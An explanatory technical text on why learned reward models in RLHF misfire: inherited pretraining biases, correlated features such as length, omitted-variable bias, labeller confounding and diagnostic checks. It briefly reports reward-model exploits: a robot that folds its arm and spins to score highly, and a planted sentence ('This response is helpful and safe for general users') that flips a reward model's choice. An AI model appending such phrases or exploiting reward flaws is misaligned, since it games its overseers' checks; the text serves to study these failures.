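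Analysts don't choose the units of a network's internal features, but some features are much stronger than others, and training probably favours the stronger ones in the same way. Most of these features come from pretraining, when the underlying language model learned to predict text. If training does favour the stronger features, two reward models trained on the same comparisons should differ when their base models differ.

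Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this by training reward models from two starting points, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, with the same comparisons and settings. They then had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

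The gap was widest early in training, narrowed, and then stabilised about a third of the way through. It was smaller for models trained on more data, but Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. Even then, reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both other families. A striking gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method that preserves more of the base model. The narrowing suggests that the comparisons contained some relevant information, so the problem looks more like near-collinearity than a complete absence of evidence. Presumably few labellers compared one-word answers to such a question, which would leave the base model with a large influence.

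The influence extends to style. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, found that they slightly favour text written by their own base model, regardless of the training data. The features a reward model relies on can also be fragile. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reversing a model's choice by rewording both answers without changing their meaning, or by adding a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one. The researchers attribute this to features that predict choices in the training data but become unreliable after small edits. Their method kept rewording until the choice flipped, so it shows that such edits exist but not how common they are.

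### Accurate reward models that fail in use

Robot experiments by Tien and colleagues in 2022 were an early systematic demonstration that a reward model can pass ordinary tests and still be wrong. In the reaching task, the reward model predicted 97% of unseen choices, but the robot trained on it folded its arm and spun. That robot succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. The reward model scored this spinning much higher than successful reaching, so the failure came from the learned reward and not from the search for good behaviour. In the test data, it had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach.

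Tien and colleagues also varied how many irrelevant features, such as joint angles and speeds, the reward model received in the reaching task. The robot performed worse as the number of these features increased. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of the robot's performance throughout, and some changes that raised accuracy made the robot's behaviour worse.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measures how the damage grows as a system searches harder for high scores. Simulated robots plan by sampling 256 possible sequences of actions, scoring each with a learned reward model and acting on a weighted average. The search is harder when the weighting favours high scorers more strongly. The reward models predicted between 75% and 97% of held-out choices, yet hard search cut the true return by up to 76%.

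More data solved this problem in one task but not in another. When the robot had to open a drawer, moving from gentle to hard search reduced the true return from 707 to 504 with 500 simulated comparisons, but raised it from 899 to 948 with 2,000. When the robot had to slide a plate, the same move reduced the true return from 977 to 319 even with 2,000 comparisons.

Bakshi and Bose prove a result that helps explain why the number of comparisons alone is so uninformative. The result assumes that the reward is linear and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. For any combination of features, we can divide its variance among the plans the robot considers by its variance among the labelled pairs. The number of comparisons that guarantees a benefit from searching grows in proportion to the largest of these ratios. In the running example, suppose that correctness and length vary independently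 in a language model's new answers, and that each has a variance of 1 both there and in the labelled pairs. The largest ratio is then 1 if the two features were uncorrelated in the labelled pairs, 10 if their correlation was 0.9, and 100 if it was 0.99. It grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

Their results with human labels show how a test can miss the gap. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer-opening attempts and agreed with the true ranking on nearly all the pairs they felt able to judge. The resulting reward model had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 97%, but under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The cause seems to be that the researcher could not rank the attempts in 55 of the pairs. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used the true order but left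 out the 55 close pairs, the drawer never opened. A test of easily judged pairs therefore gives little evidence about the distinctions a search depends on.

They also measured how well the scores tracked the true return across the plans the robot was choosing between. For the drawer, the reward model trained on 500 comparisons had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return across those plans. In a hopping task, the correlation was 0.08 on individual steps in the labelled data but 0.66 across the candidate plans. In both tasks, results on the labelled data were a poor guide to how well the scores tracked the true return across the plans.

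### A diagnostic procedure

A developer can begin with features that are easy to measure, such as correctness, length, formatting and politeness. For each comparison, the developer calculates the feature differences and rescales each one so that its average square is 1, which removes the effect of units. The developer then computes Σ, the matrix of average products of these differences. The eigenvectors of Σ are independent combinations of features, and each eigenvalue measures how much the matching combination varies in the data. Together, the eigenvalues are called the spectrum of Σ. In the running example, the eigenvalues are 1 + ρ, for correctness plus length, and 1 − ρ, for correctness minus length.

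If an eigenvalue is zero, the rank condition fails and no amount of similar data will help. A small but nonzero eigenvalue means that learning will be slow. How small is too small depends on the intended use, so the developer should compare the spectrum with the variation in the answers that the system will have to score. A combination of features that hardly varies in either the comparison data or those answers does no harm.

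Labeling errors can make the spectrum suggest that features vary separately when they don't. Suppose the correct answer is longer in every comparison, but an automatic checker marks the wrong answer as correct in 1% of them. The measured correlation will be 0.98 instead of 1, and the rank condition will appear to hold. The few pairs that seem to break the pattern are worth reading, because they may all be mistakes. The spectrum also covers only the features that were measured.

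The same test has further problems when applied to the features inside a neural reward model. If the final layer has 4,096 features, the rank condition requires at least 4,096 comparisons. Even with plenty of data, training may have merged correctness and length into one feature. The spectrum of the learned features could then look fine even though the model can no longer tell the two apart.

A second check is to train the reward model on progressively larger samples and plot its accuracy on two held-out sets, one of ordinary pairs and one of pairs that reverse the usual correlation, such as short correct answers against long wrong ones. If accuracy has levelled off on the ordinary pairs but is still rising on the reversed pairs, more data of the same kind is helping, and the variance factor roughly indicates how much more is needed. If both curves level off close to the best achievable accuracy,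 the model has learned to separate those features, though it may still confuse others.

A low, flat curve on the reversed pairs is harder to interpret. Moya and colleagues found one when they trained linear models on between 200 and 50,000 comparisons, with a correlation of 0.75 between causal and spurious features. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose slightly, while accuracy on reversed pairs levelled off just below 50%. The simulated labellers responded only to the causal features, so an unrestricted logistic regression would have found the right weights given enough data. But the experiment capped the overall size of the weights, and a cap that is too tight leaves some weight on correlated spurious features however much data there is. The fitting method may therefore have contributed to the plateau, along with the comparisons.

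Stopping training too early can have a similar effect. In another run with simulated labellers who ignored the spurious features, Moya and colleagues followed the weights over 15,000 training steps. The spurious weights overshot their predicted values and then drifted down, but were still above them at the end. Moya and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to score differences too large for their approximation. Gradient descent also moves slowly along combinations of features that vary only weakly, which could contribute. Before blaming the data for a plateau, a developer should train for longer and loosen any restriction on the weights.

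The range of sample sizes matters too. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a study of simulated robots, reports that standard methods soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, and attributes this to growing reliance on spurious features. But with a correlation of 0.99, only about ten of 2,000 comparisons would be informative, so slow learning over this range would be hard to distinguish from no learning.

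Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a developer may want to measure how strongly the model relies on spurious features. In their work on selecting ties, Moya and colleagues hold out pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features, and average the squared difference between the two scores in each pair. This average should be zero. If it stays well above zero as the sample grows, more data is not removing the reliance, although the same doubts about the fitting method apply.

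The third check is to train several reward models that predict held-out choices equally well, and compare their scores on the answers that matter. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) did this with 25 reward models. Their accuracy was similar on familiar data, but their scores diverged on unfamiliar data, especially when their base models came from pretraining runs with different random seeds. Given 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same preference data, starting from the same foundation model. Their scores differed by more than a constant shift, which would have been harmless.

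Disagreement between equally accurate models shows that the comparisons and the training procedure together do not uniquely determine the scores. It does not show whether more data would help. To find out, the developer can repeat the exercise with larger samples and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

Agreement among refits can be misleading, because models trained in the same way can share the same mistake. With perfect correlation in the running example, every run that starts from zero and measures length in hundreds of words ends at (1, 1), so the refits agree completely but are all wrong. Bakshi and Bose found a milder version in their robots, where disagreement among five reward models understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Refits are more informative if they differ in things that should not matter, such as the base model, the random seed or the scale of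 the inputs.

A more demanding check deliberately looks for models that fit the comparisons but make different predictions. The developer fixes the reward for length at a series of values, retrains the rest of the model each time, and keeps every model that fits about as well as the best one. Statisticians call this a profile likelihood. In the running example, with a correlation of 0.99 and 10,000 comparisons, the models that pass a conventional 95% test predict that labellers choose the correct answer between 87% and 89% of the time when it is longer, and between 76% and 95% of the time when it is shorter. With perfect correlation, the second range runs from 0 to 100%, and more comparisons of the same kind do not narrow it.

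## Checking for features that were left out

The spectrum and the variance factor cover only the features that a developer has measured. Suppose a reward model's features include an answer's length but not its correctness. The model will then give length weight that belongs to correctness, even if the two vary separately in the data. Econometricians call this omitted variable bias. Unlike near-collinearity, which only slows learning, this bias does not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

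### How length inherits the weight of correctness

The arithmetic is simplest if labellers rate how much better one answer is than the other, instead of just choosing. Suppose the rating y follows

y = α·Δc + λ·Δl + noise,

and the analyst regresses y on the length difference Δl alone. We can split the correctness difference into a part that length predicts and a remainder, Δc = δ·Δl + u. Here δ is the slope from a regression of Δc on Δl, and the remainder u is uncorrelated with Δl. Substituting gives

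y = (λ + α·δ)·Δl + (α·u + noise).

Nothing in the second bracket correlates with Δl, so the regression coefficient on length is λ + α·δ, the weight on length plus the omitted feature's weight times the slope. The bias, α·δ, does not depend on the number of ratings, and it disappears if labellers ignore the omitted feature (α = 0) or if length does not predict it (δ = 0).

Now return to choices and the running example, with a true weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on length. Every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, with lengths one unit apart, and the correct answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. The slope δ is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Labellers choose the longer answer 88% of the time when it is correct and 12% of the time when it is wrong, so overall they choose it

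0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 65% of the time.

A model whose only feature is length converts this rate to log-odds and gives length a weight of 0.63. The standard error is about 0.066 with 1,000 comparisons and about 0.0066 with 100,000. With the larger sample, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.64, which is very narrow but centered on the wrong value.

If the model includes both features, the error goes away. Pairs in which the longer answer is correct show that α + λ = 2, and pairs in which the shorter answer is correct show that α − λ = 2, so the weight is 2 for correctness and 0 for length. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the length weight is 0.107, which is larger than before, so an analyst who chose the model with the smaller standard error would choose the wrong one.

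Fresh comparisons from the same source would not reveal the mistake either, because the longer answer does win 65% of the time, and length alone allows no better prediction. The mistake does harm when a language model trained on these scores learns to write longer answers whether or not they are correct. That changes the 70% that the weight depends on.

A neural reward model can leave out features even though it reads the whole answer. The labeller may have reacted to something that isn't in the text, such as the result of running the code or looking up a fact. A small network may also be unable to tell a valid proof from an invalid one, even with the full text of both, and a feature the network cannot compute counts as left out in the formula.

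Often the network can compute the feature but makes mistakes. Suppose the model gets its information about correctness from a checker that sometimes picks the wrong answer of the pair, at random and regardless of length. With unlimited comparisons, it would arrive at these weights:

| How often the checker is right | Weight on measured correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0 | 0.63 |
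| 80% | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 1.91 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

A checker that is right four times out of five removes less than a fifth of the bias, because the model still uses length to get information about correctness that the checker missed.

### Omitted features that are unrelated to the others

Leaving a feature out of a choice model can bias the other weights even when it is uncorrelated with the other features, which does not happen in linear regression. Suppose labellers also value politeness, with a weight of 1, and that one answer in each pair is more polite, independently of which is correct. The more polite answer wins 95% of the time when it is correct and 27% when it is not. An analyst who cannot see correctness observes the average, 61%, and estimates a politeness weight of 0.45 rather than 1.

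The weight shrinks because the logistic formula fixes the amount of randomness in a choice. A linear regression would add the effect of the missing feature to its residual, whose variance it estimates separately. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate variance to estimate, so when unseen differences in correctness make choices look more random, it can only fit them with smaller weights. Adonis Yatchew and Zvi Griliches derived the size of this effect for the probit model, which uses normally distributed noise, in *Specification Error in Probit Models* (1985). Suppose the original noise has variance 1, and the omitted feature is normally distributed, independent of the others, and adds variance v to the score. Then every remaining weight is multiplied by 1/√(1 + v), so the ratios between weights don't change and a weight of zero stays at zero. In the logistic model, these results hold only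 approximately.

The same shrinkage explains why length received a weight of 0.63 in the earlier example, rather than the 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 given by the linear formula.

Shrinkage makes it risky to compare weights between models. When the analyst adds correctness, the weight on politeness can jump from 0.45 to 1 even though the two features are independent, and the analyst could wrongly infer that they are negatively correlated. It is safer to compare predicted choice rates, since both models predict that the polite answer wins 61% of the time overall. Shrinkage also affects training. If correctness is harder to detect in mathematics than in casual conversation, the reward model's scores for politeness will be shrunk more in mathematics. Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty will then favour politeness less there, although labellers value it equally in both.

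### Does spurious weight survive when nothing is missing?

The omitted variable formula applies only when something is missing. The theorem by Moya and colleagues described earlier, in which spurious features generically keep some weight on unlimited data, applies even when the model includes every causal feature. It assumes that score differences are small and that Σ, the matrix of average products of feature differences, has full rank. For one causal and one spurious feature, each scaled so that its average squared difference is 1, their solution reduces to

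weight on length = 2(μ_l − ρ·μ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

Here μ_l and μ_c are the average amounts by which winners exceed losers in length and correctness, and ρ is the correlation between the two differences. The paper calls the term with μ_l mean bias, which is present whenever winners tend to be longer. The term with ρ·μ_c is correlation leakage, in which length gets weight meant for correctness, and either effect can occur without the other.

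The paper then splits a trained model's error on new kinds of comparison into two parts. The first is the gap between the best weights for the new data and the weights that unlimited training data would produce. The second is the gap between the weights from unlimited training data and the weights learned from a finite sample. More training data reduces only the second part.

The two parts of the error differ in size in the length-only model. Suppose the longer answer is correct in only 30% of the new pairs, so that the best length weight for those pairs is −0.63. Measured by average log-likelihood, the first part of the error is 0.19 however many comparisons the developer collected. The second is typically about 0.02 after 1,000 comparisons and 0.002 after 100,000. Moya and colleagues also show that, to a first approximation, the loss from a shift is proportional to the spurious weight times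 the change in μ_l, so a spurious weight does little harm while the old relationship between length and winning persists.

The split is sound, but it is an identity that holds for any model, so it does not show that the permanent part is above zero. That claim depends entirely on the theorem, which has the exception noted earlier for choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

To see where the exception comes from, let d be the feature difference between two answers shown in random order, and let θ† be the labeller's true weights. The difference between winner and loser is d if the first answer wins and −d if it loses. For a given d, its average is

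d × (2σ(θ†·d) − 1), which is close to d × (θ†·d)/2 when scores are small.

Averaging over all pairs gives μ = ½Σθ†. Since the learned weights w satisfy Σw = 2μ and Σ has full rank, w = θ†. If the true weight on length is zero, then μ_l = ρ·μ_c, so the two channels, mean bias and leakage, cancel exactly.

The running example shows this even though its scores are not small. On average, winners exceed losers by 0.76 in correctness and by 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.30 in length. Winners are longer and length correlates with correctness, so both of the theorem's conditions hold, yet the formula gives length a weight of zero. The approximation does distort the weight on correctness, giving 1.52 instead of 2.

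In the paper's proof, the spurious weight would be zero under "exact cancellation". The proof excludes this case because it would almost never occur if μ and Σ were arbitrary. But μ depends on Σ and on what labellers care about, because labellers decide which answers win. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature leaves preferences unchanged. If choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model, the cancellation always occurs.

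In their discussion section, they reply in part that the theory does not require Bradley–Terry labellers and "depends only on feature-difference statistics". The formula does hold for any μ and Σ, but a developer also needs to know what would produce a μ that fails to cancel when labellers ignore length.

### Where the simulated spurious weight came from

The paper's simulations help answer this because they generate data in several ways. In one run with linear models, Moya and colleagues used no labellers and drew the feature differences between winners and losers directly from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean μ and a covariance matrix C. By Bayes' rule, an answer whose features differ from its rival's by d then wins with probability σ(2μ·C⁻¹d). A Bradley–Terry labeller with weights 2C⁻¹μ would choose with the same probabilities, and those weights are generally nonzero for the spurious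 features. Training converged to these weights because the data matched the choices of a labeller who cares about the spurious features.

In a second run, simulated Bradley–Terry labellers responded to both causal and spurious features, so a nonzero spurious weight again correctly described their choices. In a third run, described earlier, the labellers responded only to the causal features, and the spurious weights overshot and then drifted down. By the calculation above, these weights converge to zero as the amount of data grows.

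A separate simulation of reward learning used five items and three kinds of comparison. In every pair, the items differed by the same amount in the spurious feature as in one of the causal features. These differences are perfectly collinear, which violates the theorem's condition that Σ has full rank. The comparisons therefore determine only the sum of the two features' weights, so the spurious weight that remained in the simulation has a different cause from the one in the theorem.

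The paper's neural network experiment is the most informative, because the network's accuracy on reversed pairs stayed near 25% up to 128,000 comparisons. Labels depended on a quality q that the network never saw. Its input was a scrambled mixture of spurious features and causal features, where each causal feature equaled q plus noise about as variable as q. Judging by the paper's settings, one spurious feature, a "shortcut", followed q with far less noise than any causal feature. In such data the shortcut is the best available measurement of quality, so a model trained to predict choices should rely on it. This is the same problem as the checker that is right 80% of the time, but in a more extreme form.

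The experiment is therefore good evidence for a permanent error, but the error arises because the causal features are poorly measured. Real reward models could easily have the same problem, since a confident tone is easier to detect in a text than the truth of a claim.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with DPO to choose between pairs of hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and the number of employees did not, but they had a correlation of 0.99 with overall quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on pairs like those in training, 74% when the correlation was absent and 64% when it was reversed. It had learned something about the causal features, because a model that relied only on the other features would have scored below 50% when the correlation was reversed. But with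 only 5,000 training comparisons and such a high correlation, slow learning could account for the whole drop. The experiment did not vary the number of ordinary comparisons, so it can't show whether more of them would eliminate the drop.

### Wrong formulas and short training

A model can include every causal feature and still be unable to express the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then fail badly, even with unlimited comparisons from perfect Bradley–Terry labellers. The paper proves that DPO finds, among the rewards that the language model can express, the one whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that labellers compared more often. This weighting makes no difference if the language model can express the true reward, but otherwise the result depends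 on how often labellers compared each pair.

In one example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The language model has one adjustable number, u, and can express only rewards of u, −u and 0 for these answers, in that order. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, whose true rewards differ by 1, the fitted u is about 1. The second answer, which is the best, then gets the lowest reward. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, u is about −0.43, and the second answer correctly ranks first. If the other two comparisons are equally common, the second answer drops from first to last when comparisons between the first and third exceed about 65% of the data. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions does not fix the ranking.

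Gopalan and colleagues argue that a language model typically cannot represent the true reward exactly, because it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer. Their argument establishes that some gap is likely but gives little indication of its size. A model with billions of parameters may or may not come close to the true reward on the answers that matter. The weighting by frequency comes from the logistic loss, so it applies equally to a separate reward model.

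This kind of misspecification can lead the reward model to give weight to length. Suppose people value additional detail only up to a point, but the model assumes that each additional detail is worth the same. A correlated feature such as length can then improve the fit by compensating for the leveling-off that the model leaves out, even with unlimited data.

Stopping training too early can also leave spurious weight. When the weights start at zero, the first training step moves them in the direction of μ, so in the running example length starts out with 0.4 times as much weight as correctness. Under the small-score approximation, the weight on length rises to about 15% of the final weight on correctness and then falls slowly back towards zero. Longer training on the same comparisons removes this error, but not errors caused by an omitted feature or a wrong formula.

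### Adjusting for features that can be measured

If the missing feature can be measured, it can be added to the model. The most prominent use of this idea is in rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model that gives each language model a single strength, which includes any advantage the language model gets from style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, first posted in 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. They divided each length difference by the two answers' combined length, so a difference of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens than between answers of 520 and 500.

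After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later showed that the list of features was incomplete. It added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which another language model classified on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The ranking changed again. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Both analyses caution that unmeasured factors may remain, and the votes cannot show that the current list is complete.

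Adding features can also introduce an error. Suppose language model X explains its reasoning in 80% of its answers and language model Y does so in 20%. An explanation adds one unit of length and raises the reward by 1, and the two models are otherwise identical. X then beats Y 64% of the time. If the analyst controls for length, the regression gives length a weight of 1 and gives X and Y equal scores, because the value of the explanations is counted as an effect of length, as if they were padding.

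Length here is a consequence of quality, so holding it fixed removes part of the effect that the analyst wanted to measure. Li and colleagues note that a chain of reasoning could raise both the length and the quality of an answer, and they planned randomised trials to separate the two. Tone raises the same difficulty. Arena found that very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, and suggests that this reflects users who asked the chatbot to insult them, for whom a harsh tone made the answer good.

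Whether to adjust therefore depends on why the feature and quality are correlated. If one language model was trained to be wordy for no good reason, controlling for length corrects its rating. If good answers need more words, the same control penalises good answers. The regression fits equally well in both cases. An analyst who also measured whether each answer contained an explanation could include both features instead of choosing whether to adjust for length, provided that some short answers contained explanations and some long ones did not.

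*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret an adjusted weight. The study collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who put their own medical questions to pairs of language models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. But after adjusting for formatting, citations and which models wrote the answers, the researchers estimated a weight on length of 0.118 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.32). They conclude that length contributes little to perceived quality once other factors are controlled for.

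The interval is consistent with that conclusion, but also with a moderate effect. The weight might have shrunk for at least two other reasons. If the better language models also write longer answers, the regression attributes their wins to the models' strengths and estimates the weight on length only from variation among each model's own answers. Bold text, which had a weight of 0.63, is also probably correlated with length, so the regression may be attributing some of length's effect to bold text. When clinicians gave a reason for their choice, about a third cited depth and detail, more than cited accuracy. Deeper answers are usually longer, so length may again be partly a consequence of what they valued.

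The adjusted and unadjusted ratings of the language models had a correlation of 0.96, which the researchers take as a sign that style does not drive the ranking. But the correlation is high mostly because the strongest and weakest models are so far apart. Near the top, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dropped by 46 points after the adjustment and lost first place. The intervals extend about 50 points on either side, though, which is too wide to determine the order of the leading models in either version.

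### Looking for an omission in a trained reward model

Some features are too expensive to measure across a whole dataset but can be measured on a small part of it. A developer can pay experts to judge correctness in a random sample of pairs and then fit

log-odds of choosing A = k × (difference in reward model scores) + α·Δc.

If the reward model already fully accounts for correctness, α should be close to zero. For the length-only model in the running example, α is 2 and k is 0, because the scores add no useful information once correctness is known. With 100 checked pairs, the standard error of α is about 0.34, small enough to detect an omission of that size. Checking those pairs is a far better use of money than collecting another 100,000 ordinary comparisons.

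The experts' judgements must be more reliable than the signal already in the reward model, or the test will understate the omission. A positive result shows that the scores are missing something that labellers responded to, but not whether the network lacked the feature, measured it badly or was not trained for long enough.

A developer can also look for an omission without naming the missing feature, by fitting the length weight separately for different kinds of prompt. In the example, the weight would be 0.63 where the longer answer is correct in 70% of pairs, 0 where it is correct in half, and −0.63 where it is correct in 30%. If the true reward had a single length weight and the model included everything else that mattered, the estimates would agree apart from sampling error. Disagreement suggests that something is missing, although labellers may just want longer answers to some kinds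 of prompt. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since a missing feature may relate to length in the same way for every kind of prompt.

Gopalan and colleagues' result suggests a similar test for a wrong formula. The developer gives more weight to some types of pair, chosen by their features and not by which answer won, and refits the model. A correctly specified model would give the same rewards, apart from sampling error. A model that cannot express the true reward will usually shift towards fitting the pairs given more weight.

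### Bounding the effect of what remains unmeasured

No set of checks can rule out every missing feature, but the developer can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a missing feature would have to be to change the conclusion. In the linear case, the developer rearranges the omitted variable formula. If the estimated weight on length is b, the true weight is b − α·δ, and the developer tries plausible values of α and δ.

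When the data are choices, the calculation must also allow for shrinkage. Suppose the developer knows only that labellers choose the longer answer 65% of the time, which implies a length weight of 0.63 if the model omits no features. The table gives the true length weight if the model omits a feature, such as correctness, that favours one answer in every pair.

| How often the missing feature favours the longer answer | Missing feature has weight 1 | Missing feature has weight 2 |
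|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.79 | 1.33 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.07 | −0.62 |

The entry of 0 is the running example. Negative entries mean that labellers dislike length, which the missing feature hides. The right-hand entry for 60% is more surprising. The missing feature is correlated with length, so leaving it out should inflate the estimate, but the true weight of 0.74 is above the estimated 0.63 because shrinkage outweighs the bias from correlation. A developer who used only the linear formula would wrongly lower the estimate.

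If the developer assumes that the missing feature has a weight of at most 2 and that it favours the longer answer in 50% to 70% of pairs, the true length weight lies between 0 and 1.33, so it is partially identified. More comparisons would estimate the 65% more precisely but leave this range almost unchanged.

The assumptions behind such a range must come from outside the choice data, but measured features can guide them. A developer might find that the strongest measured feature has a weight of 1 and favours the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and then ask whether a missing feature could plausibly be twice as influential. In the study of clinicians, bold text had a weight of 0.63 per standard deviation. Ignoring shrinkage, an unmeasured aspect of quality with a weight of 2 on the same scale could account for all of that weight if its correlation with bold text, after allowing for the other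 features, was about 0.32. If the unmeasured aspect had a weight of 1, the correlation would have to be 0.63. A language model may well use more bold text when it has several important points to make, so a correlation of 0.32 is plausible, but one of 0.63 would need more explanation.

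## Checking who judged which answers

A reward model can leave out facts about the labeller as well as features of the answers, and collecting more comparisons fixes neither omission. One problem is confounding, where something about the labellers, such as their goals, affects both the prompts and answers they see and the answer they choose. The other is heterogeneity, where labellers want different things, which causes difficulty even if a developer assigns prompts at random.

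### When labellers write their own prompts

Many comparisons come from people who type a question, read two answers and pick one. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics more often than lay people do, so they receive answers full of jargon. Experts also like such answers more than lay people do.

To put numbers on this, suppose half the labellers are experts, who choose the more detailed of two answers 88% of the time whatever the question. The other half are lay people, who choose it 27% of the time, again whatever the question. Experts write 90% of the technical prompts and 10% of the everyday ones. On technical prompts, labellers choose the detailed answer

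0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 82% of the time,

and on everyday prompts they choose it 33% of the time. A reward model with no information about the labellers will learn that technical questions call for detail and everyday questions for brevity, although nobody's taste depends on the question. If the developer had assigned the prompts at random, the rate would have been about 57% for both kinds.

Whether the 82% is an error depends on its use. If the same people keep asking the same questions, it correctly predicts how often users will prefer the detailed answer. It becomes inaccurate when the mix of people asking each question changes, for instance when a hospital gives the system to patients, who ask technical questions but want plain answers.

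A developer can test for confounding by giving some prompts to labellers who did not write them. With 100 reassigned technical prompts, the choice rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 57% from 82%. The test is imperfect because a new labeller may not know what the prompt's writer wanted.

### An experiment with two aims

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied an extreme case in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In one part, labellers asked for assistance and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmless answer. Labellers judged each type of prompt by only one criterion, so nobody judged the harmlessness of answers to ordinary requests or the helpfulness of answers to provocations. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*,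 had filled this gap with synthetic labels.

With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, half for each aim. The share of comparisons in which the prompt type matched the aim ranged from 100%, as in the original data, to 50%, where the prompt gives no information about the aim. They compared three reward model designs, all of which received the aim but not the prompt type. The base model was a small neural network that took the aim as an input alongside a language model's numerical summary of the text. The multihead model condensed the text into features without using the aim, then scored those features with a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model added another network that learned to predict the aim from the features, while training adjusted the features to make that prediction fail. This was meant to remove clues to the prompt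 type, which a network can easily learn to use as if they caused the choice.

The table gives accuracy on new mismatched cases, such as a labeller who cares about helpfulness judging answers to a provocative prompt.

| Training comparisons in which aim and prompt type match | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
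| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When the training comparisons were completely matched, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, compared with 64% to 68% on matched ones. The two more elaborate models did slightly worse than the simple one, so better architecture could not make up for the missing judgements. When 10% of the training comparisons were mismatched, accuracy on mismatched cases rose by 5.4 points for the adversarial model but only 1 point for the base model. Reducing the match to 50% lowered the adversarial model's accuracy on matched cases only slightly, from 68.4% to 66.3%.

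Because the models knew each labeller's aim, the experiment mostly measures the effect of poor overlap. An unrecorded aim would be harder to deal with. The adversarial model also beat the multihead model by 0.8 points at a 50% match, where the text contains no clues to the aim that it could remove, so part of its advantage may come from restraining the network in general. As in the UltraFeedback experiment, all the training sets were the same size, so the results don't show how far more data would help, although more data with a 100% match would add no mismatched cases.

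### Correcting for recorded aims

A developer who has recorded the labellers' aims can correct the choice rates. The developer estimates the rate separately for each aim u, then averages using each aim's share of the whole population, instead of its share among the people who wrote that kind of prompt:

P(A over B with prompts assigned at random) = Σ P(A over B | prompt, answers, u) × P(u), summed over the aims u.

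Statisticians call this backdoor adjustment. For the technical prompts in the medical example, with expertise as u, it gives 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27, or about 57%. The formula requires a record of every confounder. It also requires overlap between aims and prompts, which the original HH-RLHF data lack.

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, build a version of DPO on this formula. They treat the labeller's task as the confounder in HH-RLHF, and the community as the confounder in SHP, a dataset of votes on answers from 18 Reddit communities. Their method inserts each value of the confounder into the prompt and averages the training loss over all of them, or over a random sample if there are many. They report better results than ordinary DPO on benchmark datasets.

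As written, however, their training objective departs from the adjustment formula. It pairs each recorded choice with every possible aim, including aims the labeller did not have. In the medical example, an expert's choice of the detailed answer would also count, with equal weight, as a lay person's choice. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the best fit for both groups is the uncorrected 82%. To reach 57%, training would have to pair each choice with the aim of the labeller who made it and average over aims afterwards. The reported gains may therefore come from something else, such as the extra variation in the prompts.

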